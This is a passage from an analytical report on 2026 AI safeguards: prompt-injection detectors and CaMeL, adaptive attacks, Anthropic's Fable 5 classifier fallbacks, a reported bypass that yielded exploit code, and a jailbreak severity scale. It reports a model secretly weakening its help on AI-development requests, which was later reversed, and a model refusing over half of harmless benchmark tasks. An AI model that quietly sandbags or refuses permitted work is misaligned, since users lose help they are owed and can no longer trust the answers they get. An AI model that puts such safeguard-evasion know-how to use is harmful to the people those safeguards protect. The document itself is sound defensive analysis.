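AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to inspect the agent's behaviour after each action. The model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and reasoning, and the latest action, and judges whether that action serves the request. In the example, it could notice that the user asked for one email and the agent is preparing a second. Meta doesn't show the model the tool outputs directly, because hostile text in them could mislead it too. Meta also instructs the model to give the agent the benefit of the doubt.

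In Meta's own tests, AlignmentCheck running on Llama 4 Maverick, a large Meta model, detected more than 83% of hijacked agents and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless runs. It raised far more false alarms with small models. The large model adds a noticeable delay. In one published log, two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, and an agent may take dozens of actions. Meta describes AlignmentCheck as experimental.

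CodeShield checks the code that an agent writes, using fixed rules instead of a language model. It can catch insecure code even when no attacker is involved. For example, a coding agent may copy an insecure database query from a popular web page. CodeShield first runs a quick scan, which takes about 60 milliseconds and settles about 90% of cases, then runs a slower analysis of about 300 milliseconds on the rest. On hand-labelled code samples, 96% of its alarms were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code.

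### What the second check adds to the first

AgentDojo is a public benchmark of 97 tasks in which an agent works with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. Chennabasappa's team ran the two injection checks on published recordings of ten models attempting these tasks, with and without an injected instruction. If a check flagged a recording in which the attack had worked, the team counted the attack as stopped. If a check flagged a harmless recording in which the agent had completed its task, the team counted the task as lost. The test did not include CodeShield.

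| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

For a developer who already uses PromptGuard, adding AlignmentCheck stops 77% of the attacks that PromptGuard misses, lowering the attack success rate by 5.78 percentage points. It also lowers task completion by 4.33 points, so the agent fails about 1 in 11 of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. For a developer who already uses AlignmentCheck, adding PromptGuard is an easy choice because it stops 39% of the remaining attacks and lowers task completion by only 0.41 points. The two tools miss some of the same attacks, so 1.75% of attacks succeed when both are used, compared with 1.23% if their misses were independent.

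Whether AlignmentCheck is worth using depends on how often agents encounter injections. If 1 task in 1,000 contains one, then over a million tasks AlignmentCheck would prevent about 58 hijackings, but agents would complete about 43,000 fewer tasks, or roughly 750 fewer for each hijacking prevented. That could be reasonable for an agent that moves money, but it is hard to justify for one that summarises the news. Meta recommends the full check for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions, and is exploring a version that runs only when an action looks risky.

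The benchmark also has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the injected text replaces information the task requires, so the agent could not have completed the task under any defense. On the original benchmark, GPT-4o with no defense completed 60.9% of tasks under attack. Adding an injection detector cut this to 32.0%, while a much simpler defense, repeating the prompt, raised it to 69.9%. A detector can therefore make an agent under attack less useful than it would be with no defense, although flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the lost tasks.

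### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Meta's test used a single fixed style of attack, and the team warns that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against a wider range of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against AgentDojo's fixed attack and against attacks that an automated system had adapted to each defense.

Several filters were much weaker in the second test. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. For a classifier from the company ProtectAI, the attack success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. Both filters also cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model tested, because they removed harmless content that the agent needed. PromptGuard disrupts few tasks, but it was among the less effective defenses.

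The attacks' success also depended on how much the user left open. PIGuard missed 17.3% of the adapted attacks when the user named the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. In the second case, the agent is supposed to take instructions from the document, so a filter has little basis for distinguishing a hostile instruction from a legitimate one. This weakness is serious because people delegate tasks to agents largely to avoid spelling out every step.

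### Why there is no single best detector

Akinrele and Gowda's detailed results, from May 2026, show how much the ranking of detectors can change between settings. One of their test sets contains conventional injections and ordinary harmless prompts. Another combines injections with hard negatives, which here are harmless prompts that contain suspicious-looking words. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught when it could flag at most the stated share of harmless prompts.

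| Detector | Conventional set, 5% flagged | Hard negatives, 1% flagged | Hard negatives, 5% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count filter | 15.5% | 23.2% | 54.5% |
| DeBERTa, trained by the researchers | 29.3% | 35.2% | 60.0% |
| LLM Guard, an existing product | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

LLM Guard is the best of the three on the conventional set, but on the hard negatives it caught 1 of 339 attacks at the 5% limit. It runs the same ProtectAI classifier that Ma and colleagues tested. A tendency to react to suspicious words would help explain why their agents failed so many more tasks with that classifier in place.

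The ranking can also change with the permitted false positive rate. On the hard negatives, DeBERTa leads the word-count filter at 1% and 5%, but at 10% the word-count filter catches 75.2% and DeBERTa 64.3%. This reversal is weaker evidence than LLM Guard's collapse, because DeBERTa's results at the 10% limit had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across the three versions the researchers trained.

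A detector that protects an agent needs a very low false positive rate because the agent reads many texts for each task. If the detector has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless text, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 such texts is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With a 1% chance per text, it is still 18%. But when limited to a 1% false positive rate, the best detector in the table misses almost two thirds of the attacks among hard negatives.

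### CaMeL's limits on what an agent can do

PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck can stop an attack only if they recognise it. Willison argues that in application security a 99% detection rate is a failing grade, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. CaMeL, a research system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts what an injected instruction can do even when the instruction goes undetected.

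CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model plans which tools to use, but receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. In the meeting minutes example, it would write a short program to open the minutes, find the client's address, and send the report there. The quarantined model reads the minutes and returns the address, but has no access to tools. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each value came from. Before sending the email, it applies a policy, such as allowing known addresses and asking the user about any others.

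The second email is never sent, because the program contains no step for it and the model that read the injected line can't add one. This protection works however the attacker words the instruction, as long as the interpreter works correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that the interpreter's language, a restricted form of Python, keeps features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a language designed for security.

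CaMeL guarantees which steps the agent can take, but not that the data in them is right. An injected line might lead the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and the program would then send the report there. Willison's 2023 proposal, on which CaMeL builds, had this weakness, and CaMeL's policies are meant to fix it. But someone has to write and maintain those policies, and users who have to approve one email after another may start approving everything without looking. A policy about addresses also doesn't prevent a misleading summary.

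A sandbox is simpler. It confines the agent to certain files, tools and network connections, and can prevent leaks by email by blocking email entirely. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one email and block another based on where the address came from.

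The guarantee also doesn't hold when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that an agent may include text from an untrusted source in its instructions to a second agent, which then treats the text as a trusted request. They fixed this by making agents pass such text through a separate channel that the second agent's privileged model can't read.

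The team tested both versions on its own extension of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the separate channel. These tests used no policies, so they measured only whether an attack could change an agent's steps.

### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

The privileged model has to write its program before it receives any tool output. It needs the format of each result in advance, and it can't add steps based on what a document contains. This design is poorly suited to a request to do everything on a to-do list, because the steps depend on what the list contains.

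Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, another agent benchmark. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest. Adding policies could lower it further, since they block some actions and interrupt others.

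LlamaFirewall's two checks together reduce task completion on AgentDojo by about 5 points, but the benchmarks and models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. Ma and colleagues provide a better one because they tested filters and system-level limits on the same tasks. In their tests, CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

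Other built-in limits reduced performance less. Progent restricts tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request, while ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, only if it can be traced to the user. Each lowered performance by at most 7 points, and attack success stayed at or below 11% even when the user had left the action open. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so its result should be checked independently. Progent's result suggests that developers can get much of the benefit of hard limits without losing as much performance as they would with CaMeL.

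Stronger models also make the benefit of CaMeL harder to measure. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent test without CaMeL. Peters-Gill's team cautions that this may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, since large-scale red-teaming with adaptive attacks has succeeded against every frontier model tested. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because it associated the setting with prompt injection. Such a high refusal rate would make an agent look both safer and less useful than it is in ordinary work.

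Learned filters and built-in limits can compensate for each other's weaknesses. A filter may detect a misleading document even when it leads to no action that a limit forbids, and a limit still applies when the filter misses an attack. Neither guarantees that an agent's work is correct.

### Measured results from agent products in 2026

Anthropic uses both kinds of layer. It trains Claude by reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contain prompt injections, and rewards the model for recognising the injections and refusing to follow them. For its browser agent, it also uses classifiers to scan all untrusted content entering the model's context.

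Anthropic acknowledges that training and classifiers affect only what an agent tends to do, so it also sets hard limits on what the agent can reach. If passwords never enter the sandbox, no prompt injection can leak them from it. These limits also reduce how many actions users have to approve. Anthropic provides a container in which Claude Code, its coding agent, can run unattended, without asking the user about each action.

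The clearest product figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts to hijack a browser agent succeeded when the model was reasoning and had no safeguards, compared with 0.5% when it had them. The safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that had got past the model's training. With safeguards but no reasoning, the agent resisted every attack in all 129 test environments.

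The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July, also had a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The same article reports that in a broader test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

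Repeated attempts matter because many agents may read the same hostile web page, giving its author many chances. VentureBeat reports figures from an earlier Anthropic system card, from February 2026, for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. As in the tests of Gemini's probe, failures cluster on the harder cases.

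Results from different tests can't be compared directly either. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 on another Gray Swan benchmark, far below the 31.5% for the newer Opus 4.8 in the browser without safeguards. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and reports a robustness score instead of an attack success rate.

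## The launch and repair of Claude Fable 5's safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to vetted partners in Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Project Glasswing gives defenders of critical software early access to Anthropic's most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Because Fable 5 was the same model, only its safeguards kept those capabilities from the general public.

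Fable 5's classifiers were much more noticeable than Anthropic's earlier ones because they covered far more. The version Anthropic tested in December 2025 would have refused about 1 request in 2,000. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of biology questions related to weapons. For Fable 5 it blocked most of biology and chemistry, partly because the model could now carry out real scientific tasks. It also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people protecting the model from cyber misuse. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic launched with classifiers it knew were too broad and planned to narrow them later.

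### What happens to a flagged request

At launch, the classifiers that users knew about covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). When one flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead. Anthropic chose this fallback because it considered an answer from Opus a far better experience than a refusal.

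Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to debug a login page and a classifier mistakes the request for an attack. In the Claude app, Opus answers in the same conversation, with a notice about the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation then stays on Opus. The programmer can switch back, but the flagged message is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback unless they edit it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

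The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback. For example, a programmer who asks for a summary of a web page about a recent attack might lose access to Fable 5 because of code on that page.

Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when a request is blocked, the API returns a technically successful response that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually includes the category of the classifier that fired. A program that looks only for error codes could therefore mistake the refusal for an answer.

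The developer must request the fallback in every call, because no setting turns it on for a whole account. Retry buttons and similar features often build their own calls and can leave out the fallback. If a product runs several agents, only the blocked one moves to Opus. Sending the same request to Fable 5 again doesn't help, since the flagged text is still in it.

If the classifier fires before Fable 5 has written anything, the developer's users receive an answer from Opus. If it fires partway through, the text already written stays on the screen and Opus continues from there. This is convenient when the request was harmless, but when it was harmful, the text left on the screen can still reveal harmful information.

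### Who pays for a block

Switching models in a long conversation normally costs extra. A provider caches its processing of earlier messages and charges less for reusing it, but a second model can't use the first model's cache. It has to process the whole conversation again, at 1.25 or 2 times the ordinary input price. For fallbacks from Fable 5, Anthropic charged only a tenth of the ordinary price. At launch, it also charged nothing for input when a request was blocked before any output.

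By October, Anthropic had changed the second rule and begun charging for early blocks by the classifiers for biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It said these classifiers had the lowest false positive rates. Early blocks by the cyber classifier remained free.

The charge probably deters only casual attackers. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 2,000-token prompt costs two cents. At that rate, repeating the 198,000 attempts that red-teamers made on Anthropic's earlier probe-based system would cost about $4,000, which a criminal group could afford. Legitimate users also have to pay the charge, such as a biology student whose question triggers the classifier by mistake.

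### Why Fable 5 blocks requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic deliberately set the cyber classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this range of blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin as much larger than in any earlier launch.

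The company later sorted cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defenses by attacking them, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
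| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing malware for defense | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The margin lies mostly in the third category and partly in the fourth. Anthropic doesn't consider the third category very dangerous, but blocking much of it makes the classifier less likely to miss something in the second.

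Fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify. Suppose a wrong block does harm F and a missed harmful request does harm H. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + H)

If H is 1,000 times F, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a fallback answer reduces the harm of a wrong block to a tenth, the threshold drops to about 0.01%. These ratios are invented, and the formula assumes that the fallback model can't provide the dangerous help itself. The fallback model therefore has to be useful without being capable enough to be dangerous in that field.

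Anthropic also expects the margin to protect against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that makes a request look only slightly safer than it is may unlock harmless tasks inside the margin without reaching the dangerous ones beyond it. That seems right for such jailbreaks, but the margin gives no protection against a universal jailbreak.

### The 5% estimate and the complaints

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared directly with the earlier classifiers' refusal rate of 0.05% of requests, because a session may contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, a session rate of 5% would mean fallbacks on about 0.26% of requests, or five times the earlier rate. This is a rough estimate, because sessions differ in length and fallbacks cluster among people who work in the blocked fields.

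*Claude Fable 5*, by the security testing firm CovertSwarm, says that an office worker would hardly notice the 5%, but for someone doing security work "that 5% is the job". The firm also found that the classifiers caught a lot that wasn't a real threat.

The safeguards blocked some ordinary requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example. One example can't establish an error rate, but this one shows that the biology classifier blocked material far removed from weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

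### The safeguard that users couldn't see

A different kind of safeguard applied to requests related to developing advanced language models. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would identify these requests and make its help less effective without telling the user. Someone working on such a model could therefore get a worse answer and believe it was the best Fable 5 could do.

AI researchers objected strongly. Nathan Lambert, quoted by Understanding AI, called a model that silently becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". Others worried about the effect on benchmarking and public-interest research. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows scientific progress. Some well-known users, including the business professor Ethan Mollick, praised the model's performance and didn't focus on the restrictions.

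Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for their limits, so they have to be robust. Anthropic believed it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly with very few false positives. It then decided this was "the wrong tradeoff" because users should know which safeguards apply to them and why. It apologised and made these requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8.

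The original reasoning has some basis, because an attacker who doesn't know that a safeguard was triggered can't easily correct the prompt. But the evidence on how much such feedback helps attackers is mixed. The government testers who found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's earlier classifiers could see live scores, whereas in Google DeepMind's experiment, repeating an attack worked better than learning from failures.

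The harm from secrecy is much clearer. A researcher comparing Fable 5 with another model could publish wrong results without knowing it. Users also couldn't report false positives they couldn't see, so outsiders had little way to check that these were rare. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction altogether. Anthropic kept it, and the company's later description of it covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and building systems that train a model across many machines.

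### The bypass and the export-control order

Three days after the launch, on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the national security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

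The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order described the method as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. That statement mentioned only the discovery of flaws, while the company's fuller account of June 30 also mentions the exploit code.

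Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1, after almost three weeks.

In over 99% of cases, the new classifier blocks the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure doesn't measure protection against new methods or substantial variations on this one.

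As a side effect of the repair, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't give a figure for the increase. Its 2025 experiment with fast retraining had the same side effect on graduate-level biology questions. Debugging is much more common, so even a small increase could affect many people.

### Whether the bypass exposed anything new

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. When it tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report, several less capable ones found them too, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

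This is strong evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. A task that even a small model can complete doesn't show what Fable 5 would do with a harder target. A better test would apply the technique to a flaw that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but its published comparison doesn't establish this by itself.

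Before the launch, Anthropic's outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a product, all developers would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process based in law and technical facts. It thought the June order did not meet that standard.

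No neutral party applied an agreed standard to the bypass. Anthropic was judging its own product. Amazon, whose researchers reported the problem, is a Glasswing partner and offers Claude through its cloud service. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI belongs to the same government that issued the order. Tech Jacks Solutions had made a related complaint in *Three Stakeholders, One Safeguard Update*, that no independent evaluation of the classifier existed.

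Several outside organisations had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Their tests measured how hard the safeguards were to break, but deciding whether a particular break justified withdrawing the product was a separate matter. Anthropic pointed out that the industry had no common scale for that decision, and proposed one when Fable 5 returned.

### How the proposed severity scale works

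The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Anthropic drafted it with its Glasswing partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results:

total = G + B + W + D

G is the capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. B is the jailbreak's breadth, W is how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and D is how easy it is to discover or obtain. The total determines the initial level. If G is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

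Imagine a jailbreak that gets a model to do one restricted type of analysis. Its discoverer has reported it privately to the developer.

| Criterion | The imagined jailbreak | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Saves an expert some time | Medium |
| Breadth | Works on many targets, but for only one type of task | Medium |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Low |
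| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work and remains confidential | Zero |

If someone then publishes the method, the discoverability score rises to the maximum, even though the model hasn't changed. If other widely available models can later do the same analysis, the capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak used to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards &amp; rates jailbreaks*, reports two more of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of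 a database attack copied from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

An assessor can raise the initial level but can't lower it. They can raise it if, for instance, the developer has no quick way to repair the weakness or several jailbreaks are more dangerous in combination. One severe result can also justify a higher level, even if the technique is narrow and unreliable.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass produced no capability gain, so it would score CJS-0. Someone who expected the technique to work on harder targets would give it a higher score. With the scale, the June dispute would have focused on which targets to test and which models to compare. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the draft doesn't appoint an independent body to assign the scores.

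Measuring only the gain over existing tools has another weakness. If jailbreaks of five companies' models all give the same dangerous help, an assessor who counts the other four as existing tools would score each jailbreak as zero, even though repairing all five would make the world safer. Assessors could correct this by using the rule that lets them raise a score, but the rule is optional.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary repairs as soon as it confirms how severe they are. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, planned 24-hour monitoring of the main reporting channels, and offered the government earlier access to new models and safeguards. The July version of the scale was an early draft, and no agreed industry version seems to have replaced it by December 2026.

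### The August biology update

Fable 5's biology safeguards had a different problem: they blocked almost every biology question. In an August 7 update, Anthropic let through most everyday questions about health and education, such as what a laboratory result means or what might cause a symptom. Healthcare workers could also get more help with clinical tasks.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then generated new training data from the constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful and dual-use requests. Anthropic had built its 2025 classifiers the same way, but this time most of the new work went into the rules describing allowed uses. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

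Fable 5 still sent dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic didn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. Such requests are hard to sort because beneficial research often involves dangerous material. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed the blood pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* presents the update as a careful bet that weighs the risk of withholding useful help against the risk of helping with a weapon.

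Raising a classifier's threshold reduces fallbacks but also lets through more dangerous requests. A classifier that gets better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones can reduce fallbacks without letting more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says its classifier became better at subtle distinctions, which is plausible because adding harmless examples had a similar effect on the 2025 classifiers. But the 85% figure can't show how much of the change came from this improvement.

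Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for requests it was meant to catch, and the new one causes 150. If the new classifier still catches all 100, wrong fallbacks fall from 900 to 50. If it catches only 80, they fall to 70. Total fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases, but in the second the classifier misses a fifth of the requests it should catch.

### What Anthropic published about missed requests

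The August announcement gives no miss rate for either version of the biology classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new one "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research requests, but "generally" could mean 99% of them or 90%. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the company did publish the share of disguised harmful questions that its classifiers blocked.

When Anthropic ran standard cyber tests on Fable 5 without trying to evade the safeguards, the classifiers prevented any progress. An outside partner sent the model harmful cyber requests in single messages, and it fulfilled none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could start again whenever it was blocked. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models, but not perfectly. Most of the tasks in that test were simple,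 and Anthropic hadn't seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

All these results depend on which attacks the testers tried. They don't measure the share of harmful requests that gets through in everyday use. No developer can measure that share directly, because some missed requests look harmless to every available check. But a developer can run the old and new versions of a classifier on the same known attacks and publish both results. That would have answered the main question about the August update without revealing the attacks.

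### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model's cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from a change to the rule rather than from the classifier applying the same rule more accurately. Users could now search for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them.

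Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, again with a Mythos version of the same model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's products, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If these were the only two types, cyber requests accounted for about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

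If Fable 5.1 started from the level of the August update, biology fallbacks would now be about 9% of what they were at launch (0.15 × 0.60). This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the two reductions at different times and on different traffic. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's, but the article gives no miss rate to support this.

Anthropic also extended fallback to its Opus models as they became more capable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and the corresponding page for Fable describe the arrangement in autumn 2026:

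| Model the user chose | Higher-risk cyber request | Dual-use biology request | Restricted AI development request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Fable 5.2 uses the same fallback models for cybersecurity and biology. Opus 5 answers biology questions that Fable can't, but its riskier cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic evidently judges a model's danger separately in each field. The system blocks attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5, with no fallback.

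Fallback therefore requires Anthropic to keep older models running, and it becomes less satisfying for users as the gap between models grows. A security engineer who pays for Fable 5.2 but repeatedly gets answers from Opus 4.8 may have good reason to seek looser safeguards.

### Access for vetted users

By autumn 2026 Anthropic had two trusted access programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company combined two earlier arrangements into the cybersecurity programme on October 6. Project Glasswing had given selected organisations access to Mythos, and the original Cyber Verification Program had loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less capable model families.

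The combined programme has three tiers. To show how they differ, Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage attacks five times each. The table also includes ordinary access. The results come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Access | Work it is meant for | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
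| Ordinary | Code review, patching, finding flaws in one's own source code | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's defenses | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar targets | Not given | Not given |

The classifiers blocked every trial without verified access at the first prompt. The 46 blocks in the Defense Access tier are what Anthropic would want, because that tier is not meant for carrying out attacks. But four trials in the tier succeeded, which suggests that the line between analysing a vulnerability and exploiting it isn't always clear. No safeguard intervened in the Red Team tier, so the 16 failures there reflect the limits of the model. The test doesn't measure how well the tiers resist someone trying to get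 around them.

The more dangerous tiers have stricter entry rules. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, but only organisations can apply for Red Team Access. Even with Red Team Access, real-time blocks remain on actions such as deploying ransomware. Anthropic reviews applicants for the Specialized tier together with the US government. Verified users generally have to let Anthropic retain data to look for misuse.

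One argument for wider access is that defenders have already used the models to find many flaws. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026. By October, more than 33,000 of the flaws found by partners and by Anthropic's own scans had been rated high or critical in severity. These figures show that the models are useful to defenders, but not how many of the flaws attackers would have found or how many organisations have repaired them.

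In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it also offers Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks repairs. Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 this way without joining the Cyber Verification Program. They get its findings through a product built for defensive work, which seems a sensible compromise between open access and none.

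The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations more permissive biology safeguards for their internal research and development. It addresses the gap that the August update left for professional biologists. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can also apply through the program for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

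Anthropic's Usage Policy states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which is fair given the wide safety margin. The holder of a verified account, however, may receive dangerous help without triggering any block, so Anthropic has to rely more on checking these users' identities and reviewing their activity over time.

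## Misuse monitoring for customers who keep their own data

Reviewing an account's activity over time requires storing it, but many businesses buy AI services on the condition that the vendor stores nothing. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced systems in which the customer keeps the record and software searches it for misuse.

### What a stored record reveals

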